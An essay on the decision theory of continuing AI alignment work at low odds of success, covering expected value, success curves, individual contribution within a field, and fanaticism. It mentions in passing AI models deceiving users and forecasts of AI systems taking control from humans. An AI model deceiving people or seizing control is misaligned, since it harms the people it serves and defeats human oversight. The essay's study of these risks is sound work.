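# Is it rational to keep working on AI alignment when success seems improbable?

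## The case for giving up, and what it assumes

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems, including ones more capable than people, to act as intended and without causing catastrophic harm. Some people who do this work think it will probably fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers in the field, told his colleagues in a 2022 post that humanity was not going to solve the problem. Whether such people have good reason to carry on depends partly on facts about AI and partly on the older, more general question of when it makes sense to pursue something one does not expect to get.

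Suppose a researcher named Ruth has spent six years on methods for detecting when an AI model is deceiving its users, and she gives alignment a 5% chance of success. That figure is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). It describes her uncertainty. She can't check it against past cases, the way an insurer checks a rate of house fires, because nobody has watched many civilisations build advanced AI and recorded how many survived.

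She also needs the idea of expected value, the average worth of an option. One calculates it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A raffle ticket with a 5% chance of a £1,000 prize has an expected value of £50. Buying it for £10 is a good purchase, even though the buyer expects to lose in the everyday sense that losing is much more likely than winning.

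### Four things "success" can mean

Ruth's friends did not say what they meant by success, and there are at least four candidates:

- Her own project works: her method reliably catches deception.
- The field solves the problem: somebody, somewhere, finds a way to keep systems more capable than people acting as intended.
- Developers adopt the solution in time: the companies building the most advanced systems use it before a badly aligned system does irreparable harm.
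- Humanity survives.

A technical answer is only part of what has to go right, as Carlsmith (2025) noted in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* before turning to the technical part alone. Developers also have to adopt it. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for slowing everyone down together. Under that pressure, a sound method that took an extra six months to apply might go unused.

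Here are Ruth's credences on all four, next to those of an equally invented colleague, Tomas.

| | Ruth | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Own project works | 60% | 10% |
| The field solves the problem | 20% | 80% |
| Solved, and adopted in time | 5% | 60% |
| Humanity survives | 24% | 88% |

Ruth thinks her detector will probably work on the models she can test, but that the wider problem is much harder. She sees a 20% chance that someone solves it and, if so, a 25% chance that developers adopt the solution in time, so she puts alignment at 5% (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05). She thinks survival is more likely than that, because governments might halt development or the dangerous systems might never arrive. If she treats survival as certain when developers adopt a solution and 20% likely when they don't, its total probability is 24% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24). Another pessimist might think that AI systems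 beyond human control would probably leave people alive. If that person used 60% instead of Ruth's 20%, they would put alignment at 5% and survival at 62%.

Tomas is the reverse case. He is working on a long shot that he expects to fail, but he expects humanity to be fine. He thinks one of the many other approaches will work, that three in four solutions would reach developers in time, and that humanity would have a 70% chance of being fine even without a solution.

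Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The field as a whole could still have better than even odds. If three approaches each have a 30% chance of working and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 66% (1 − 0.7³). If all three depend on the same assumption and fail together when it is mistaken, the chance stays near 30%. Christiano himself hopes that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another.

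### How pessimistic informed people are

Christiano opened the first of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, on 9 November 2026, by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In a takeover as he defined it, transcribed in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursuing goals run things as humans do now, and a person who tried to stop them would get no further than a person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he was describing a loss of control, which some or all people might survive.

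That month he gave several estimates of different risks. He put the chance of a takeover within the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his estimate for the next three years, which assumes that AI companies take no proactive steps. He also told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance that within a year there would be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government, whether or not it did.

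In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, estimated the chance of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*). He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, and called that "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both men gave only lower bounds, but if their actual estimates are near those bounds, they think survival is much more likely than not.

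Surveys of larger groups give lower odds. The best source for recent odds is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports answers an expert panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid, where a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The same panel gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described the newest survey of AI researchers on 7 November 2026. More than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but we can't infer from this how likely they think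 a catastrophe is.

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is older. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of an audience at Harvard, who averaged 50.5% on a slightly different question before the event began. They had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, so their average is weak evidence of what other people think.

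The most extreme estimates come from individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probability of "doom" as 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, above 95% for Yudkowsky, and below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The list is second-hand, and "doom" means extinction for some and permanent loss of power for others. It does show that some of the people who know the technology best are confident optimists. But their optimism may not be about alignment research. A person can put the risk near zero because she thinks the problem will be solved, or because she thinks dangerous systems are a long way off and there is little to solve yet.

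Many of these figures also depend on what people go on to do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies develop AI at full speed. In the paper's model, a common rule for all developers lowers that chance to 5.8%, or to 3.8% if the starting estimate is 25%. The size of the drop depends on the model's assumptions about how much extra time improves safety, so the results should not be treated as precise. But the 75% applies only to development at full speed, and the odds would be different under another course of action.

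Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to putting numbers on the risk at all. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, so a senior researcher's figure suggests expertise that no one has. This seems right as a complaint about how the public hears such numbers. Axios similarly observes that, inside a company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But Ruth still has to decide whether to go to work, and that decision involves some view of her chances, whether or not she puts a number on it. Gold's argument should make her modest about that view. She can hardly distinguish 5% from 15% on evidence this thin, and none of the published figures bears directly on her question of whether a working method will be found and used.

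### The argument

Suppose that Ruth keeps her 5% all the same. The case for giving up then runs:

1. Success is improbable.
2. It is irrational to pursue an end that one expects not to reach.
3. So one should stop.

"Success" in the first premise and "end" in the second have to refer to the same thing. If Ruth's end is to build a detector that catches deception, she has a 60% chance of achieving it, and the argument does not apply to her. It does apply if her end is for developers to have a solution in time, which is probably closer to why she took the job.

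A medical example casts doubt on the second premise. A doctor has a patient who will die within weeks, and only one treatment is left. It cures one patient in twenty, who then lives about another twenty years, but it makes every patient miserable for two weeks. The doctor expects the treatment to fail, yet hardly anyone would call her irrational for offering it, because the expected gain is a year of life (0.05 × 20) against two bad weeks. If the cure rate were one in ten thousand, the expected gain would shrink to about eighteen hours for the same two weeks of misery, and stopping would seem kinder. She expects failure in both cases, so that expectation cannot be what makes the second attempt a bad idea.

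The premise holds when a person believes that the end is impossible, or so nearly impossible that no realistic stakes could make up for it. For example, a man might try to build a perpetual-motion machine, a wheel that turns forever and drives a generator, which the conservation of energy rules out. If he accepts the physics and keeps building with the aim of getting the wheel to run, that is irrational, if it is even possible. (He may like the carpentry, but that is another end.) In the usual version of this story, he believes the wheel will work. The premise then doesn't apply to him, because he expects to succeed, and his fault is in the belief.

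Someone could defend the argument for giving up by claiming that alignment is impossible, like a perpetual motion wheel, but they would need a reason other than low odds. Nobody has a proof that rules out alignment the way physics rules out the wheel, and someone who gives it a 5% chance of success doesn't believe it is impossible.

Another defence of the premise says that the doctor's real end is to give the patient the best available chance, which she fully expects to do. This makes her case consistent with the premise, but the premise then no longer counts against Ruth, who can say that her end is to give humanity its best chance. The defence is also too easy to use. The man in the garage could say that he is giving the wheel its best chance, and we would still need a way to decide whether that chance was worth giving.

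A better premise would be that it is irrational to pursue an end when the attempt is worth less, on average, than the best other use of the same effort. This is plausible, but the conclusion no longer follows, because a low chance of success does not by itself show that the attempt is worth less than the alternatives.

The doctor's verdict doesn't automatically apply to Ruth, though. The patient has no chance without the treatment, so the treatment accounts for the full 5%. Ruth's 5% is the chance that a whole field succeeds and that companies act on the result, and if she resigned tomorrow it might fall to 4.9999%. The doctor also knows the odds from earlier patients and will see the outcome within weeks, while Ruth has no earlier cases and may work for years without learning whether she helped.

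Her position leaves three questions open. How much does her work change the low chance of a good outcome? What attitude can help her continue work she expects to fail, without deceiving herself about the odds? And does she choose better projects when she judges them by their likely effect, or when she judges herself by how well she tries?

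## The chance of success and the difference one's work makes

The two invented researchers, Ruth and Tomas, put humanity's chance of survival at 24% and 88% respectively. Suppose some new work raised the chance of anybody solving alignment by one percentage point. On Ruth's figures, a quarter of solutions reach developers in time, and a solution in use raises the chance of survival from 20% to 100%, so the work adds 0.20 percentage points to the chance of survival (0.25 × 0.80). On Tomas's figures, three quarters of solutions reach developers in time, but humanity has a 70% chance of surviving without one, so the same work adds 0.225 percentage points (0.75 × 0.30). Ruth and Tomas therefore have almost equally good reasons to want the work done.

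People deciding whether to keep working on alignment should care about how much their work changes the probability of success. The expected impact of an action is the change it makes to the chance of a good outcome, averaged over the ways the world may be and weighted by the value at stake. The starting probability isn't part of that definition, but it can still matter indirectly if a low chance is harder to change than a middling one.

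### The success curve

Yudkowsky thinks low chances are harder to raise. He illustrates this in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Amber has invested in a drone company whose leader sees no need to think about security yet. She tells Coral, a security expert, that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Coral answers that good advice might make success five times as likely, which would move the odds against it from 1,000,000 to 1 to 200,000 to 1, and the chance would still round to 0.0%. She adds that if the project had started at 15%, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

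Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or p/(1 − p) when p is the probability of success. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On Yudkowsky's success curve, each unit of progress adds the same amount to the log-odds, and so multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If x is total progress, measured in natural logarithms, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

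A graph of p against x has the shape of a stretched S, flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. Its slope at any point is p(1 − p). One bit of progress doubles the odds, and this is what a doubling does from various starting points:

| Chance before | Odds before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in points | Slope, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 0.0099 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 9.5% | 4.5 | 0.0475 |
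| 20% | 1 to 4 | 33.3% | 13.3 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 97.4% | 2.4 | 0.0475 |

So if the curve is right, low odds reduce the return on work but don't eliminate it. If Ruth's chance of success is 5%, doubling the odds raises it by 4.5 percentage points, a little over a quarter of the gain at 50%. The curve is also symmetrical, so a small step raises the chance by as much at 5% as at 95%. Anyone who thinks Ruth should quit because her chance is too hard to move should give the same advice to an optimist who is 95% sure of success.

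Multiplying the odds of Coral's drone company by five, however, adds about four chances in a million, and almost any other use of the effort would do better. People who agree about the curve can therefore disagree about whether the work is worth doing, because they place themselves at different points on it. Holden Karnofsky, who has long funded and written about AI safety, argues in *Success without dignity* that "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", and that every improvement helps.

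Nobody has derived the curve from facts about alignment. One way to interpret it is to suppose that the problem has a fixed but unknown difficulty, and that success comes when total progress exceeds it. Then p is one's credence that the difficulty lies below the level that progress will reach. The slope measures how much credence falls close to that level, so extra work matters more when the difficulty is more likely to lie just above it. The S shape corresponds to a bell-shaped spread of credence about the difficulty.

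### When the chance itself is uncertain

Ruth could arrive at 5% in more than one way. She might think the problem is like a lottery with known odds of 1 in 20. Or she might think alignment is probably close to hopeless but could prove quite manageable. Her return is lower in the second case, and a short derivation shows by how much.

If she is unsure what p is, she should average the slope over the values it might take. Let m be the mean of p and v its variance, a measure of how widely the values spread around the mean. The average of p² is m² + v, so

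average of p(1 − p) = m − (m² + v) = m(1 − m) − v

Suppose she has a 10% credence that the chance is 50%, and a 90% credence that it is nearly zero. The mean chance is 5%, and the slope would be 0.0475 if she knew that was the chance. Subtracting the variance of 0.0225 gives an average slope of 0.025, a little over half as much. Averaging the slopes directly gives the same result, since the slope is 0.25 with 10% probability and about zero otherwise.

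All of Ruth's expected impact then comes from the one-in-ten chance that the confident pessimist is wrong. This doesn't settle whether she should plan as if the pessimist is wrong. The calculation assumes that her work would add the same amount to the log-odds of success whether or not the pessimist is right. If her detector only works on the kinds of system that make alignment manageable, her expected impact is unchanged, because the other cases contributed nothing anyway.

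Uncertainty makes work less valuable when the mean chance of success stays fixed, but many people start from a single best guess about how hard the problem is, and adding uncertainty to that guess can make their work more valuable. If a researcher is certain of a best guess that implies a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the slope is about 0.001. If he instead gives 10% credence to the problem being much easier, with a 50% chance of success, the average slope rises to about 0.026, which makes his work about 26 times as valuable.

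Relying on a single best guess of a problem's difficulty can also make work look more valuable than it is. In the forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) worried about people who think the world is just one more push away from solving a problem. Suppose the push adds 20% to everyone else's effort. If the difficulty certainly lies within that extra 20%, the push will certainly be decisive. But if the difficulty could be anything from a tenth of everyone else's effort to ten times it, with each doubling equally likely, the chance that the push is decisive is only 4% (ln 1.2 / ln 100). Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has worked on the same problem, commented on the post that a single best guess can also understate the value of work when the guess is that everyone will fail, which is the error a pessimist like Ruth is more likely to make.

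### Returns that depend on effort already spent

Cotton-Barratt's own model starts from effort. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, Cotton-Barratt considered problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't guess even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumed that a problem yields once people have put in some unknown amount of effort, and not before. As a rough expression of ignorance, he treated each doubling of that amount as equally likely between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

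ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

Each doubling of total effort adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, a pattern economists call logarithmic returns. A field's second thousand researcher-years therefore add as much as the next two thousand, and as much as the four thousand after those.

Suppose that people have already put in z units of effort without success, and let q be the chance of finding a solution before the total reaches b. The chance that one more unit succeeds is then about q / (z × ln(b/z)). Say the alignment field has used 10,000 researcher-years, an invented figure, and Ruth sees a 5% chance of a solution before the total grows a hundredfold. One more researcher-year has about one chance in 920,000 of solving the problem. If the field had used only 100 researcher-years, the chance would be about one in 9,200. Ruth's pessimism lowers the return on another researcher-year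 in this model too, since the return would be ten times as high if her estimate were 50% instead of 5%. But the size of the field matters as much as her pessimism does. Her guess about the upper limit matters much less, because b enters the formula only through a logarithm. Replacing a hundredfold with a thousandfold lowers the return by only a third.

The two models can disagree about what happens as a field grows. At the bottom of the success curve, other people's progress makes each further step more valuable, until the chance reaches 50%. With logarithmic returns, every researcher-year is worth less than the one before. Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things, since the success curve relates the chance to progress and Cotton-Barratt relates it to effort. To combine them, suppose that each doubling of effort multiplies the odds by 2^k, where k is some constant.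 The gain from one more unit of effort is then

k × p(1 − p) / z

At low odds, k determines how the field's growth affects the value of Ruth's work. If k is 1, doubling the effort doubles the chance of success, and each researcher-year is worth about the same as the last. Growth makes her work more valuable if k is greater than 1 and less valuable if k is less than 1.

Repeated failure lowers the chance of eventual success, but it can also raise the chance that the next effort will work. Suppose Ruth began with a 50% credence that alignment is impossible in practice and spread the other 50% evenly over ten doublings of effort, so that each doubling had a 5% chance of working. After nine doublings without a solution, her chance of eventual success has fallen from 50% to 9%, all of it in the tenth doubling. That doubling is therefore more likely to work than the first one was, although it takes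 512 times as much effort.

For many problems, extra research only brings forward a solution that would have come anyway. Cotton-Barratt estimated the value of fusion research on that basis. He assumed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a working reactor would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then yields about $22.

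Alignment has a deadline, and a solution that arrives after irreparable harm may be worth nothing. But nobody knows when the deadline is, so speeding up the solution might still matter. If Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that the solution would otherwise come less than a year too late, and every day in that year is equally likely, then speeding it up by one day has about one chance in 3,650 of making it arrive in time.

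*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should work on such risks early, because returns diminish and more people will probably join later. The argument is stronger if AI systems take over much of the research, as Christiano hopes they will, because total effort could then grow very quickly and a year of human work would be a smaller part of it.

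### What could tell the models apart

One way to test how the chance of success depends on effort is to look at how informed people's estimates of it changed as the field grew. If the chance rose from 1% to 2%, then 4%, then 8% over three doublings of effort, that would fit the bottom of a success curve on which doubling the effort doubles the odds. A rise from 1% to 2%, 3% and 4% would fit logarithmic returns. But estimates also fall when AI advances faster than expected, and people who can hardly distinguish 5% from 15% can't reliably report changes this small. Forecasts of narrower results, such as whether some method will catch a given share of planted deceptions by a given date, would be better evidence.

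Other fields provide a second kind of evidence. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, Kwa (2022) noted that mathematicians had proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially, as would happen if returns were logarithmic. His data predate AI systems that prove major conjectures, and now that these exist, the number of mathematicians is no longer a good measure of the effort going into mathematics.

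Cotton-Barratt also tried to explain why a whole field might have roughly logarithmic returns. In one of his simulations, researchers work at once on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. After 1,000 units of effort, an extra unit achieves about a quarter of what it achieved after 200 units. Exactly logarithmic returns would make it a fifth, so the approximation is decent. He expects the approximation to break down near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery matters far more than the rest.

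Both models can fail because of how a problem is structured. A reader of Kwa's post gave the example of COVID vaccines. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody can distribute a vaccine to billions of people for that money, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a lot. Kwa made an exception for problems that nobody knows how to approach, such as teleportation, where doubling the effort may produce no progress.

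Alignment seems to contain problems of both sorts. Many tasks, such as detecting deception and testing models before release, vary in difficulty and are useful separately, so logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for them. Keeping control of systems far more capable than people may be a single large problem with no agreed approach. If so, nobody has good reason to extrapolate from returns on the smaller tasks, and the value of further work on it depends mostly on whether someone finds a way to begin.

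### One researcher among thousands

These calculations mostly concern the whole field, but Ruth is only one member of it. Suppose 5,000 people work on alignment and together double the odds of success over ten years, raising the chance from 5% to 9.5%. Dividing that gain of 4.5 percentage points equally among them gives each person about one chance in 110,000 of making the difference between success and failure. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether it is legitimate to divide the gain this way.

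The simplest defence of it is what Derek Parfit called the share-of-the-total view. *Dilemmas* (Carter) explains that, on this view, if you and a friend together save 100 lives, you get credit for 50. Parfit thought this was bad arithmetic. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) gives a version of his counterexample in which five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Each can claim five lives. But if one of the five could have saved somebody else elsewhere, he should have done so, because the 25 would have lived anyway. Ruth should likewise ignore her share of the credit and ask what would be different without her.

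The worry is that one person's action would make no difference. Kagan replies with the example of a butcher who orders 25 more factory-farmed chickens each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 don't change how many chickens suffer, and one causes 25 more to suffer. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of her purchase is that one more chicken suffers. In general, if one of n actions triggers a total effect B, each has an expected effect of B/n. This is the same as an equal share of the total, but it is an average over possible outcomes.

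Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, showed that this reasoning can fail badly. He imagined a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's method, buying one shirt would cause about one more to be printed. But a buyer who knows the sales record knows that hers will almost certainly not be sale number 18,001. If monthly sales were normally distributed with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance that it was would be about one in 80 billion, and her expected effect would be less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. Budolfson concluded that the chance of making the difference depends above all on how far away the threshold is likely to be.

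The same reasoning applies to the success curve. At a million to one, Coral's drone company, like the T-shirt buyer, is so far from the threshold that one more contribution is very unlikely to reach it. But Budolfson's argument requires reliable knowledge of that distance. The T-shirt buyer has years of sales figures, and nobody has comparable data for alignment. People who can't estimate how much work a problem needs to within a factor of ten must give some credence to amounts close to what they will actually do. This is why the average is a fair starting point for Ruth, though not a final estimate.

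The philosopher Richard Chappell gives another reply to Budolfson in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). If a system has so much slack that one person has no reason to act, the group may have no reason to act either. Applied to alignment, this counts against the view that the field's work matters but Ruth's doesn't. If 5,000 people have no realistic prospect of reaching the threshold, all of them should consider doing something else. If they do have a realistic prospect, then adding them one at a time must raise the chance at some point, and Ruth needs a special reason to think that her own contribution adds nothing.

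She might have such a reason if her contribution is useless without someone else's. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, compared people in some situations of this kind to walkers in a flat valley, where no one can reach higher ground by moving alone. A safety method and a company's willingness to use it, for example, are each worth nothing without the other. Parfit had earlier held that people in such cases must consider the effects of what they do together. In this draft he withdrew that claim and said that each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given what the others are likely to do. For Ruth, that means multiplying any gain in the field's chance by her 25% credence that developers will adopt the solution in time. If she thought that figure was zero, she would be in the flat valley, because a better detector would not make success any more likely.

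Julia Nefsky, a philosopher who works on collective harm, is less convinced by the appeal to expected value. In a passage that Chappell discusses in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she observes that the relevant cases involve either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. Some cases may have no trigger. Kagan describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person and each adding too little current for the victim to feel, though all thousand together cause agony. He treats this case as harder than the butcher's but concludes that every collective action case involves a trigger, so expected value reasoning applies here too. Budolfson notes that Nefsky has objected to the arguments for that conclusion.

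Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, proposes that an act can help to bring something about even if it makes no difference to whether it happens. In her view, some causal contributions are superfluous and don't help, like a bucket of water poured on a fire that is already out. Her proposal would give Ruth a reason to continue even if her absence would change nothing. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, doubts that helping is a reason in such cases, because if the outcome is the same either way, it is hard to see what the help was for. Even if Nefsky is right, the idea of helping doesn't include a measure of how much an act helps, so Ruth can't use it to decide whether to work on her detector or on something else.

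She probably doesn't need it. One more experiment differs from one more switch on the torture machine because the outcome she cares about isn't a matter of perception. Developers either have a working method in time or they don't, and a small contribution can decide which. So the estimate of one chance in 110,000 can stand, with some corrections. If her 5% combines a 10% credence that the odds are even with a 90% credence that there is almost no chance of success, doubling the odds raises the chance by 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.5, and her contribution falls to one in 300,000. If somebody four fifths as good would take her job when she left, it falls further, to one in 1.5 million. Diminishing returns would lower it more, while training other researchers or choosing a neglected project could raise it a good deal.

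Her resignation might cause a drop of about that size, from 5% to 4.9999%. finm recommends "moderate fatalism" to people in her position, which means expecting not to make the difference while recognizing that the small chance of making it may still justify the effort. Whether one chance in a million or so justifies a career depends on how much is at stake.

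## Small chances and very large stakes

The usual argument for continuing at such low odds is that so much depends on the outcome. The forum post *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* (EU is expected utility) argues that even if humanity is probably doomed, trying hard to save it is worth something "on the order of saving a planetary civilization in expectation", an idea it credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Survivors might build a civilisation across many stars, and a small chance of that could be worth as much as saving one inhabited planet for certain.

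Suppose Ruth's career raises the chance that developers have a working solution in time by one in a million. She thinks humanity has a 20% chance of surviving without one, so her career raises the chance of survival by 0.8 in a million. About 8.3 billion people are alive today. Counting only them, her career would save about 6,600 lives in expectation (8.3 billion × 0.8 in a million).

Counting future generations makes the total much larger. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen, a philosopher who works on small probabilities, assumes a steady population of 11 billion people who each live 80 years. If humanity lasts another 87,000 years, a figure based on natural extinction risks alone, there will be 12 trillion future people, and Ruth's contribution is worth almost 10 million lives. If humanity lasts a billion years, her contribution is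 worth about 110 billion lives. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, cites an estimate of 10^52 future people.

With that last number, the probability hardly matters. A 1 in 10^40 chance of saving a future that large would be worth a trillion lives, and Ruth could imagine almost anything she might do having a chance that small, including resigning.

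### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to come back the next day and use magic to give Pascal an enormous number of happy days. If Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in a quadrillion, the mugger can offer a thousand quadrillion happy days, and Pascal should hand over the wallet if he maximises expected value. However low Pascal's estimate is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it.

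*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that people now use the name "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes. *On expected utility, part 2* points out that the original case also involves an adversary and a probability that is made up, unlike the odds of a lottery. Ruth faces no adversary who raises the stakes when she doubts, though her one in a million is partly made up. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest that Pascal may discount the offer when there are many equally remote possibilities on the other side, such as another stranger rewarding him just as richly for keeping his wallet. That answer would apply to Ruth only if her research were as likely to do harm as good.

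The mugger's argument relies on fanaticism, the general view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. Wilkinson defines it more exactly in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022): for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria or on physics research that has almost no chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the distant future. Someone who maximises expected value must choose the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks that rejecting fanaticism leads to something worse.

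Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid both recklessness and timidity. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%, which seems a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting anything. A theory that approves of the whole series is reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. A theory that rejects one of the swaps, however large the prize, is timid. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

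Timidity is harder to accept once its consequences are worked out. Suppose a timid theory ranks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Now suppose we change the 10% prospect so that, if it succeeds, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is surely better. We can keep making such changes, each time saving ten times as many people in the likely case and one fewer in the unlikely one. After 1,000 rounds, the unlikely case saves nobody, which leaves a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people. Every step was an improvement, but the timid theory ranks the result no higher than the starting point. Beckstead and Thomas don't recommend recklessness either, which would mean giving up any finite good for the slightest chance of an infinite one.

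Wilkinson's most ingenious argument relies on uncertainty about things nobody can change. In it, a donor prefers the safe option to the long shot. She cares about the total value in the world, past and future, and is unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. If her uncertainty is wide enough, the safe option's modest gain hardly alters her chances of reaching any given total. The long shot can then give at least as high a chance of reaching every total, and a higher chance of reaching some, so it seems plainly better. Yet if she learned how good life there had been, she would go back to the safe option, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson finds it absurd that she should choose the long shot when she knows that any answer would change her mind. His view requires accepting the bet at 1 in 10^100, even if the safe option would save a billion people.

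Philosophers still dispute this argument, and Wilkinson defends it against two critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. But he doesn't conclude that everyone must be a fanatic, because he thinks a person's preferences may be incomplete and leave the options in some of these cases unranked.

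In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. His main premise is that people live only once, and not long enough to rely on their long shots averaging out. Wilkinson replies that moral choices are different, because many people make them and the long shots can average out across everyone.

Monton also has to say where "very small" begins. He suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, according to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignored it. (A man who ignored it every day would be ignoring a 3.6% chance of dying within the year.)

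Applying any fixed threshold to single outcomes causes problems. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If there are 10,000 equally likely results, the average prize is about $5,000, but a player with a threshold of one in a thousand would have to ignore every result. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, tail discounting, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of the range, except to break ties. Cibinel (2023) argues that even this rule leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

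### Where a threshold would apply

It matters which of Ruth's two numbers one tests against these thresholds. Her 5% chance that the field succeeds is far above all of them. Her own contribution of one in a million is below Buffon's threshold but two billion times Monton's.

Monton's proposal concerns the probabilities of outcomes. On Ruth's figures, humanity has a 24% chance of surviving. Survival and extinction are both too probable for her to ignore, whether or not she goes to work, so the 0.8 in a million by which her work shifts their probabilities stays in the calculation. Tail discounting gives the same result because, as Kosonen argues, there is a real chance of futures better than extinction and of futures worse than it, so extinction isn't at either end of the range. A threshold might well remove the 10^52 future people from the calculation, if a future that large is unlikely enough,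 but the 8.3 billion people alive now would still count.

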